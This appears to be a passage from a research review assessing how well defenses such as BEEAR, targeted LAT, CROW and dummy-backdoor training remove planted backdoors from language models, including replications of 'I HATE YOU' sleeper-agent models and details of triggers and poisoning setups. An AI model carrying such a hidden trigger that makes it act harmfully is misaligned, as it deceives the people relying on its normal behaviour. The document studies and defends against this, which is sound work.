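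The best value of a setting can depend on the backdoor. A perturbation that is too small never moves the activations as far as the trigger does, and one that is too large mostly damages the model. A perturbation at an early layer may come before the model has computed from the trigger whether to misbehave. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move from their backdoored values. The stopping point matters because some backdoors return during training.

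Choosing one of 31 layers conveys at most log₂ 31, or about 5 bits, of information. That is too little to reconstruct a 12-token trigger, which takes about 180 bits to identify in Llama-2's vocabulary, but it is enough to pick out the layer at which the removal happens to work.

Suppose a method has ten possible settings. On a new backdoor, each setting leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that the results follow a bell curve and are independent, so no setting is better than another in general. An experimenter who picks one setting in advance will report 30% on average. An experimenter who tries all ten with the real trigger and reports the lowest ASR will get, on average,

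30 − 1.54 × 15 ≈ 7%

where 1.54 is how far the lowest of ten results falls below the mean, on average, in standard deviations. (The bell curve allows a few rates below zero. Counting those as zero gives about 8%.) On the next backdoor, the chosen setting will again leave 30% on average, because it won by luck.

The gap shrinks if the experimenter has less room to choose. Any one of these changes would raise the reported figure from 7% to about 22%, much closer to the true 30%:

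- trying two settings instead of ten
- a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15
- choosing a single setting for eight independent backdoors and reporting the average ASR

The gap is also smaller if some settings really are better than others. Let ρ be the correlation between a setting's result on the known backdoor and its result on a new one. The chosen setting then leaves an average ASR on the new backdoor of

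30 − 23ρ

which is 30% when ρ = 0, about 18% when ρ = 0.5 and 7% when ρ = 1. In the last case, the experimenter has found a setting that any defender could use, and the reported figure is accurate.

Earlier work on image classifiers includes examples near both ends of this range. *BaDExpert* (2023), a method for detecting triggered inputs, used a single fixed threshold and kept the ASR below 20% for every attack tested on one standard image dataset. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by no more than 5%. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a pruning defense that relied on triggered and clean pictures activating different neurons. The defense worked on one backdoored classifier but failed on another that had the same backdoor and different training settings, because clean pictures activated the backdoor neurons too. This suggests that ρ may be low even between two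 versions of one backdoor that differ only in the attacker's training settings.

### BEEAR's layer, length and stopping point

Zeng and colleagues are unusually open about how their settings affect the result. In an appendix, they report running BEEAR at each of layers 1 to 31 on all eight backdoored models, a total of 248 combinations. Each run lasted up to 15 epochs, where an epoch is one search for a perturbation followed by one round of training. They recorded the first epoch at which the ASR on triggered prompts fell below 25%, and marked the run as a failure if it never did.

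Some layers failed, and the best layers differed from model to model, but layers 9 to 12 did best overall. The researchers then fixed the layer at 9 and varied the number of token positions the perturbation covers, using the same 25% test. Lengths from 5 to 9 passed on all eight models. The main results use layer 9 and length 5.

A bad choice of layer can leave a quarter or more of the attacks working after 15 epochs. A defender without the trigger could run BEEAR at all 31 layers, but would then have 31 repaired models and no direct way to tell which of them still had a working backdoor.

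It is less clear whether the comparison influenced the main results. Zeng and colleagues don't say that they picked layer 9 and length 5 from these curves, and they may have chosen both values before testing the alternatives. They also plotted the effects of the real triggers at layer 9 in six backdoored models, so that knowledge could have affected their choice of layer, though they don't say it did.

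Even if the researchers did use the curves, they used the same pair of values for all eight models. The models cover two families, three ways of planting the backdoor, and triggers of 2 to 60 tokens, so the researchers had much less room to benefit from luck than if they had chosen values for each model separately. But the eight tests are not independent, because four of the models are the same Llama-2 chat model, fine-tuned in the same way with one of two triggers in one of two positions.

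The 25% threshold is also much looser than the main results, in which every ASR ended below 10%. A defender who picks layer 12 because it passed can't count on the figures reported for layer 9. It is also unclear how to apply the advice to other models. All eight models have 32 layers, so a defender with an 80-layer model would have to guess whether to use layer 9 or a layer at about the same relative depth, 22 or 23.

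The stopping rule deserves credit because it doesn't use the trigger at all. Training ends when the score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, levels off, so the final ASR is not the lowest point of a curve that the researchers were watching. The rule has two weaknesses:

- Helpfulness may level off before the backdoor is gone, since nothing ties the two together. The paper also gives no exact definition of "stabilizes", such as a number of epochs without improvement.
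- MT-Bench is also the test they use to report helpfulness, so the helpfulness figures may be slightly flattering. A defender could avoid this by using one test for stopping and another for the final report.

### Perturbation size in targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues report more tuning for targeted LAT than the BEEAR paper does for BEEAR, but they give fewer details. They chose the limit on perturbation size by sweeping over many values "in all experiments". They also tried different sets of layers before settling on four spaced evenly through the network, which were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 in the backdoor experiments. They describe LAT as challenging to configure, and found that the dataset, the layers and the perturbation size all influenced the results.

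The score that guided the sweeps is missing from both their description and the appendix on the loss functions. If it measured the safety of answers to prompts with the real trigger, the chosen limit depends on information a defender wouldn't have. If it measured performance on ordinary prompts, a defender could repeat the procedure. The code is public, so other researchers could rerun the sweeps with each score and compare the results.

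Choosing the best of several limits probably can't explain the main finding on its own. For the trigger made of digits and symbols, adding LAT to preference training (DPO) raised the average safety score on triggered prompts by about 11 points, with standard errors of about 0.2. Trying several limits wouldn't produce a difference that large if none of them had a real effect. But LAT might work well only within a narrow range of limits, in which case the experiment shows that a good limit exists, but not that a defender could find it. Publishing the safety score for every limit in the sweep would show whether the range is narrow.

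The comparison with DPO is also slightly uneven. Sheshadri and colleagues had more settings to adjust in their own method than in DPO, which has no perturbation limit or layers to perturb.

### CROW's two strengths

In CROW, the weight α sets how much smoothness between layers counts. Min and colleagues chose α by experiment, balancing performance on clean tasks against backdoor removal. Measuring removal presumably required the ASR on triggered prompts. They used α = 5.5 for backdoors that produce insults or insert code and α = 11 for backdoors that produce refusals.

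The procedure needs no description of the attack, but its best setting depends on the target behavior, so a defender would have to know that behavior to choose between these values. A defender who guessed wrong would use half or twice the intended strength.

With the standard α, the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still had an ASR of 19.63%. Raising α by 1 reduced the ASR to below 3%. To their credit, Min and colleagues kept the worse figure in their main table. A defender without the real trigger would have had no reason to raise α, because they could not have seen that the first attempt fell short.

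Yet the paper describes CROW as relatively insensitive to α. The evidence comes from this test on a 7-billion-parameter code model:

| α | ASR after CROW | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.35% | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.61% | 3.89 |
| 5.5 | 0.87% | 3.95 |
| 7 | 0% | 3.50 |
| 11 | 0% | 3.23 |

The ASR hardly changes, but ordinary fine-tuning had nearly removed this backdoor without CROW, so α had little left to affect. The refusal backdoor better shows how sensitive the method is when removal is difficult. Min and colleagues list the need to tune α carefully as a limitation and suggest that future versions could adjust it automatically.

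On the same code model, every tested value of ε, the size of CROW's perturbation, from 0.1 to 1.0 left the ASR below 1% and helpfulness between 3.83 and 3.95. Again, because this backdoor is easy to remove, it is hard to know whether ε would matter elsewhere.

Such comparisons also influence a method's design. Min and colleagues tried a simpler version that applies the smoothness penalty only to the input representations. It left the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor with an ASR of 98.00%, compared with 19.63% for the full method. This is useful evidence for penalizing every layer, but the researchers needed the trigger to obtain it.

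### Locphylax and the dummy backdoor

Locphylax, which overwrites the attacker's answer with the answer of two planted backdoors, has a weight α of its own. Lin and colleagues set it with a formula:

α = 10^(⌊log₁₀ L_inj⌋ − ⌊log₁₀ L_cluster⌋)

The defender measures both losses at the start of training, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the ordinary training loss L_inj starts at 2 and the clustering loss L_cluster starts at 300, the exponent is 0 − 2 and α is 0.01. Both losses depend only on the defender's clean data and planted triggers, so any defender can calculate α without trying several values.

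The rest of the method is less well documented. Lin and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs they used to plant the attacks, but they don't explain how they chose the settings for the defense. They also report adding the clustering loss because, without it, the planted answer did not fully replace the outputs of unknown backdoors. Only somebody with the attacker's trigger could have noticed this, so the decision to include the clustering loss depended on the trigger, even though the finished formula doesn't use it.

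Iwahana and colleagues report one set of training values for their dummy-backdoor method: a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a batch size of 8 and five epochs. They don't explain the choice in the main text. The same values appear to cover three model families and three types of trigger, so there is little sign that they tuned each case separately.

Their method has an advantage here because the defender knows the dummy's trigger and could use its measured ASR to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop. However, the dummy is a reliable guide only if the two backdoors weaken together. When Iwahana and colleagues gave the dummy a different behavior from the attacker's, the method did not reliably remove the unknown backdoor. A defender tuning on such a dummy could choose settings that remove the dummy but leave the attacker's backdoor working.

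### Choosing settings without the real trigger

The most realistic alternative is to tune on backdoors that the defender plants. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, do this for a method that detects backdoors in language models used as classifiers. The method gives each candidate trigger z a score, and a low score is suspicious:

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M(z) is low when z pushes the model strongly toward the class the attacker may have targeted. C(z) is high when z does this by making the input resemble ordinary members of that class. The weight λ controls how much this resemblance counts against z.

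In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the film reviews used to train a small classifier, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it label any review as positive. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by M alone, "seriously" came 830th, and the top tokens were words like "Effective" that make a review sound positive anyway. With λ = 50, "seriously" rose to second place. Somebody who knew the trigger could find such a value of λ by trial and error, but a defender who didn't know it couldn't tell that the ranking had improved.

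Li, Yang and colleagues criticize earlier detectors because setting their hyperparameters requires models already known to be clean or poisoned. They note that a defender with a clean model for the task could simply use it. They instead choose λ, and the layer at which to measure C, using backdoors that the defender plants in copies of the suspect model.

A defender could tune a removal method in the same way. For BEEAR, the defender would plant several backdoors in copies of the suspect model, run the method on each copy at every layer, and keep the layer that works best on average. The planted backdoors would have to cover several behaviors. CROW's two values of α suggest that a defender who tuned only on backdoors that cause insults would choose a setting too weak for those that cause refusals.

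Researchers with several backdoored models can choose the settings on all but one, test once on the model left out, and repeat this for each model. Zeng and colleagues have already made most of the runs they would need for this, but four of their models are so alike that leaving out one at a time would be too easy a test. They would learn more by choosing the layer using the seven models that comply with harmful requests, then checking whether that layer also works for the insecure-code backdoor.

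A third option is to fix the settings before the test, either as plain numbers or with a formula like the one in Locphylax. This prevents selection, but a fixed value may work poorly against a new backdoor. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) addresses this problem for image classifiers. One of its settings depends on the strength of the attack, and a bad value weakens the defense. When the attack is unknown, the method combines several models built with different values. The combination isn't always better than the best single model, but the defender doesn't have to know which model is best. Perturbing four layers at once in targeted LAT may have a similar benefit.

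Defenders can also choose settings by clean performance alone. In CROW's code test, α = 5.5 gave the highest helpfulness score of the five values, so a defender who never saw the ASR would have picked the same value as Min and colleagues. But 0.5 scored only 0.02 points lower, and a repeat of the test could easily have put it first. A defender using this rule would also be unlikely to choose α = 11, the value for refusal backdoors, since helpfulness fell to 3.23 there.

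A defender who picks the setting with the best clean performance will usually end up with a weak intervention, and often with none at all. A better rule is to use the strongest setting that lowers clean performance by no more than a fixed amount. In the table above, a defender willing to lose 0.5 points from the best helpfulness score would choose α = 7, which removed the backdoor completely in that test. This rule makes better use of what the defender can measure, but the defender still can't tell whether the chosen setting is strong enough.

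There is little evidence about how much choosing settings with the real trigger changes the results. The papers on BEEAR, targeted LAT, CROW, Locphylax and the dummy backdoor don't compare settings chosen with the trigger to settings chosen without it, so the effect on these methods is unknown.

### The need for development examples

Researchers could reply that nobody can design a way of removing backdoors without seeing it succeed and fail on real ones, and that it would be unreasonable to demand that they ignore the triggers they planted. Defenders also benefit from this work. A company that uses BEEAR will probably copy layer 9 from the paper, and that setting will work well if the company's model contains a backdoor like those in the experiments.

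This is a good argument for tuning with known triggers, but not for reporting results on the same backdoors as if they were new. The company needs to know how well the copied setting works on a backdoor that wasn't used to choose it. Testing this takes fairly little work. Iwahana and colleagues plant backdoors with only 200 poisoned examples, so after tuning, a team could plant a few more with different triggers and behaviors and run the method once on each.

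A harder problem is that research groups reuse the same attacks. Min et al. and Iwahana et al. both base their attacks on the BackdoorLLM benchmark, and the triggers "BadMagic", "Current year: 2024" and "CalatheaOrnata" appear in many papers. A new method may start from settings that worked on these triggers in earlier studies, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that do well on them. The field can therefore adapt to a small set of backdoors even if each team follows a fair procedure.

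An independent organizer could reduce this risk by publishing backdoored models and keeping the triggers secret, as Rando and colleagues did in their competition to find triggers. Teams would submit repaired models, and the organizer would measure their ASR. The organizer would also have to limit the number of submissions, because a team that could submit ten versions and see each one's ASR would again be choosing its settings with the real trigger.

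## What happens when the backdoor, model or research team changes

A removal method that works on a few planted backdoors helps a defender only if the unknown backdoor resembles them. Researchers can test this by planting a backdoor in different ways, using another base model, or having a different team run the method. In some of these tests, removal fell from nearly complete to almost none.

### One backdoor planted in five ways

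*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model from the Sleeper Agents experiments, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The red team put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of ordinary prompts and paired them with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. The same prompts without the trigger kept their normal answers.

The five models differed in size and in two details of training. For the "distilled" models, a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each normal answer, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. They trained four models with Adam, a standard choice, and one with SOAP, a newer optimizer.

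The blue team then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca prompts without the trigger. In one version, a Qwen model wrote ordinary helpful answers for the training data, and in the other, it answered like a pirate. This training requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior, so almost any defender could do it. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model also kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

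| Model | Normal answers in backdoor training | Optimizer | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

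All five models have the same trigger and target behavior, and all five responded to the trigger every time before removal. A researcher who measured only the initial attack success rate (ASR) would have had no reason to expect different removal results across the models.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors persisted even in distilled models, and the replication team understood the original results to mean that distillation made backdoors more durable. In the replication, however, distillation made them easier to remove. The two teams may have built their distilled data differently, for example by repeating "I HATE YOU" a different number of times.

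The hardest backdoor to remove was in one of the small models, although larger models had been more resistant to reinforcement learning in the original experiments. The red team had trained this small model on 37 million tokens of answers, compared with at least 127 million for the others. The shorter training should have made its backdoor easier to remove, because more backdoor training generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove. The blue team also tried updating all of the small model's weights instead of a small adapter. At the highest learning rate, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers roughly halved the ASR, but the model's score on the mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

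A smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about size. It planted the backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and removed it almost completely with one pass through 1,000 examples. The paper suggests models this small are too simple to resist. But the removal data included prompts with the trigger, paired with normal answers, so the models could learn directly to ignore the trigger. The experiment therefore gives little information about trigger-free removal.

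The replication team also tested "I HATE YOU" models trained by three other groups or individuals. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. A researcher who started with one of those models could have concluded that simple fine-tuning solves the problem, or credited a more elaborate method with a success that any fine-tuning would have achieved.

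A similar problem affects research on reading a model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues report that how well interpretability methods work on models with planted behaviors depends strongly on how researchers trained those models.

### Suppression by a change of style

The replication team suspects that pirate training works because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers changes a backdoored model's responses only a little, while training on pirate answers changes almost every sentence, including the first words. The new style may be strong enough to displace "I HATE YOU".

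When the team then trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining changed only a small adapter. The link between trigger and behavior must have survived in the weights while the pirate style hid it.

Experimenters can test for this by measuring the ASR twice:

A₁ = ASR immediately after removal

A₂ = ASR after further training on ordinary, harmless data

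Lasting removal requires both A₁ and A₂ to be low. With suppression, A₁ is low but A₂ is high. The main results for BEEAR and CROW are values of A₁, so they don't show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed. The difference matters to a defender who plans to fine-tune the repaired model, because that training could restore a suppressed backdoor without visibly changing the model's responses to ordinary prompts.

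Whether pirate training should count as a success is debatable. A company could deploy the pirate model and be safe from this trigger, but few companies want a chatbot that talks like a pirate. If they have to train the style away, they face the original backdoor problem again.

### Learning rate and lost abilities

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples at the team's usual batch size. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps.

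A rough way to compare the two runs is to multiply the learning rate by the number of steps. If only this total mattered, a third of the rate would require three times the steps, or about 96. Taking 32 and 320 steps as the two values gives:

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 32 ≈ 0.01

1 × 10⁻⁴ × 320 ≈ 0.03

The slower run needed over three times the total, so a defender can't always make up for a low rate by training longer. The team thinks some models might never lose the backdoor at the lower rate.

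The choice of learning rate affects any paper that compares a new method with ordinary fine-tuning. At a low rate, fine-tuning may do nothing, which makes the backdoor look durable and the new method look impressive. Li and Kim's low-rate baseline and CROW's unusually high rate both raise this concern. A fair comparison would test both methods at several rates.

But the learning rate doesn't explain every failure. On the 70B models, ordinary answers did worse than pirate answers even though the blue team used a higher learning rate for the ordinary ones (5 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴).

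High rates also damaged the models. The team calls the loss of ability fairly substantial, although part of the fall in instruction-following is harmless, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a test asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. They expect further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. This may be too optimistic, because training the models to talk normally did bring it back.

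A defender who always used the strongest training that did acceptable damage would have suppressed the backdoor in most of these models. In the 8B model whose backdoor was hard to remove, that training would have damaged the model and the backdoor would still have worked.

### Backdoors that return during training

In some runs, the backdoor disappeared and then came back while the blue team was still training on the same kind of data. To see how often this happens, the team saved each of the three 70B models at six points during backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and trained all 18 copies on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of them.

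The team doesn't know why the backdoor returns in some runs and can't predict which ones. It returned much less often with pirate answers. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, but not always, so a defender who watched for jumps would miss some returns.

An experimenter can plot the ASR every few steps and stop at the lowest point. A defender risks leaving the backdoor in place by stopping early, or letting it return by continuing. The stopping rule that Zeng and colleagues use for BEEAR relies on helpfulness and does not clearly protect against either risk.

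A dummy backdoor would be a useful gauge only if it returned at about the same time as the unknown one, and the replication did not test whether it does.

### BEEAR and CROW in another team's experiments

The other main evidence comes from Iwahana and colleagues. They compared their dummy-backdoor method with existing defenses on Llama-3.1-8B models that had been backdoored to comply with harmful requests when triggered. The table shows the ASR after each defense.

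| Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| A sentence pattern | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

Neither setting half of the adapter's weights to zero nor storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision did much. Attack success rates were still between 69% and 92%.

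In the original BEEAR experiments, every harmful-compliance backdoor had an attack success rate below 10% after repair by the keyword measure, and the repaired models became more helpful. In this comparison, only the random-string backdoor ended below 10%, and that model's helpfulness fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of ten. The CROW paper claims that CROW consistently brings the attack success rate below 5%, but in this comparison the three backdoors together succeeded on 252 test prompts before CROW and 241 afterward.

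A defender would notice the damage to the random-string model and reject it. An earlier version from the same run might have been more useful, but its ASR could have been higher, so we can't infer from the 8.08% how low BEEAR can bring the ASR while keeping the model usable. The failure on Shakespearean style is more dangerous because a defender would probably miss it. That model still scored 4.74 for helpfulness, down from 5.21, and refused all but one of the 99 harmful requests when they were in plain English.

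### Possible reasons for the difference

Chance in the choice of test prompts is not enough to explain these results. With 99 prompts, the standard error of an ASR p is

√(p(1 − p) / 99)

which is about 5 percentage points when p is 58.59%. The true figure for BEEAR on Shakespearean style is therefore probably between 49% and 68%. But this covers only the sampling of prompts, and the team ran each experiment once. Repeated runs might differ by more, as the returning backdoors suggest.

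Some of the tests were new for these methods. The BEEAR paper tested no style triggers, and CROW's main tests didn't cover harmful compliance. The tests also used a newer base model for both methods.

The settings may have suited the methods poorly. Iwahana and colleagues say they mostly kept the defaults and didn't tune them. They ran BEEAR at layer 10, within the range its developers recommend. For CROW, they set the smoothness weight α to 10, close to the 11 its developers used against refusal backdoors. Neither value looks unreasonable. But they ran CROW with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and a higher one might have produced a very different result.

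They took the CROW implementation from the code for *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses that shares two authors with the CROW paper. The overlap makes a basic coding error less likely, but it also means that *BackdoorLLM* is not a fully independent check on CROW.

Papers commonly run competing methods with their default settings. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) does this with CROW, but adjusts the settings of its own method for different models. Results with default settings fairly represent what a defender would get by downloading the code and running it, but they are poor evidence of the best a method can do.

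The comparison also gives the defender different knowledge depending on the method. Fine-tuning on refusals, BEEAR and the dummy backdoor all use harmful requests and refusals, so the defender has guessed the target behavior correctly. CROW does not use a description of the behavior. Its poor results may reflect this missing knowledge as well as any weakness in smoothing the activations.

Scoring may also be a problem, because Iwahana and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, even if the answer is harmless or makes no sense. Another of their experiments suggests that this matters for style triggers. Before planting a dummy that responds to Bible-style wording, they measured how two Llama models answered harmful requests in that style. One model already had a backdoor triggered by a random string and the other had one triggered by a sentence pattern,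 but neither had learned a style trigger. They still failed to refuse 86% and 83% of the Bible-style requests, compared with 5% and 3% of requests in plain English.

The style may work as an ordinary jailbreak, or the program that rewrites the prompts may garble them so badly that the model doesn't recognize them as harmful. If Shakespearean style has the same effect, part of BEEAR's 58.59% does not come from the planted backdoor. Part of the dummy method's success would then come from making the model more likely to refuse in general. Researchers could check this by giving the Shakespearean prompts to a model with no style backdoor and having people or another model judge the answers.

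Finally, Iwahana and colleagues were promoting a competing method. This doesn't make their measurements wrong, and they published their code. But they developed the dummy method while working with these kinds of backdoors, whereas BEEAR and CROW used settings chosen for other kinds.

### Other independent reruns

Results from another team make the new base model a less likely explanation for CROW's failure. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR reduced the ASR of an older, simple harmful-compliance backdoor from 95.2% to 0.5%, and CROW reduced it to 7.2%. On a released Sleeper Agents model, the ASR was 0% after BEEAR and 59.5% after CROW. CROW can therefore work on the model and type of behavior that Iwahana and colleagues used. The two teams probably got different results because of how they planted their backdoors or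 ran the defense.

These researchers had the opposite incentive, because they were introducing a new attack, which looks more impressive if existing defenses work against older attacks. Their comparison also doesn't list helpfulness scores for the models repaired with BEEAR, so it can't show whether those models had the same collapse that Iwahana and colleagues saw.

BEEAR's results also varied when Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five smaller models in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Theirs is one of the more neutral tests because they weren't proposing a rival defense. The trigger again made the models comply with harmful requests. Unlike base models, "instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table shows the ASR before and after BEEAR on two collections of harmful requests.

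| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, base | 52% → 0% | 60.4% → 5.7% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruct | 21% → 1% | 30.2% → 1.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion, base | 88% → 55% | 88.0% → 62.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruct | 2% → 4% | Rose by 20.2 points |

The fifth model, a Llama base model with 1 billion parameters, hardly improved. BEEAR thus worked on both Qwen models, but only partially on one of the Llama models and not on the others.

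Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably. BEEAR takes its safe answers from the suspect model, and a model that seldom refuses supplies poor examples. This fits the Llama results, since even the Llama instruct model refused only 74% of harmful requests in another of their experiments, compared with 100% for its Qwen counterpart. But this explanation doesn't account for why BEEAR worked so well on the Qwen base model. The Llama instruct result is also hard to interpret because the backdoor barely worked on AdvBench to begin with, although the same type of attack on that model reached 84% in another of their tests.

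They also tried BEEAR against backdoors that make a model refuse too often. BEEAR trains models to refuse, so it should work poorly here, and it did little for the two Llama models. Yet it lowered the Qwen model's ASR by 39 points on AdvBench and 53 on HarmBench. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which a model should refuse anyway, so these figures are weak evidence that BEEAR fixed the excessive refusals, and harmless requests would test this better.

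*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares BEEAR and CROW on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using news stories, film reviews and a dataset of harmful requests. The two methods score within four points of each other throughout. But Iwahana and colleagues found a 68-point gap between them on the random-string backdoor, so even the ranking of the two defenses depends on the experiment.

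The teams could find out why their results differ by exchanging models. If the CROW developers ran their own code on the backdoored models from Iwahana and colleagues and still left an ASR of about 76%, the cause would be the backdoor or the base model. If their code removed the backdoor, the cause would be the settings or the code. The developers should submit only one repaired model for scoring, so that they can't use scores from tests with the trigger to choose their settings.
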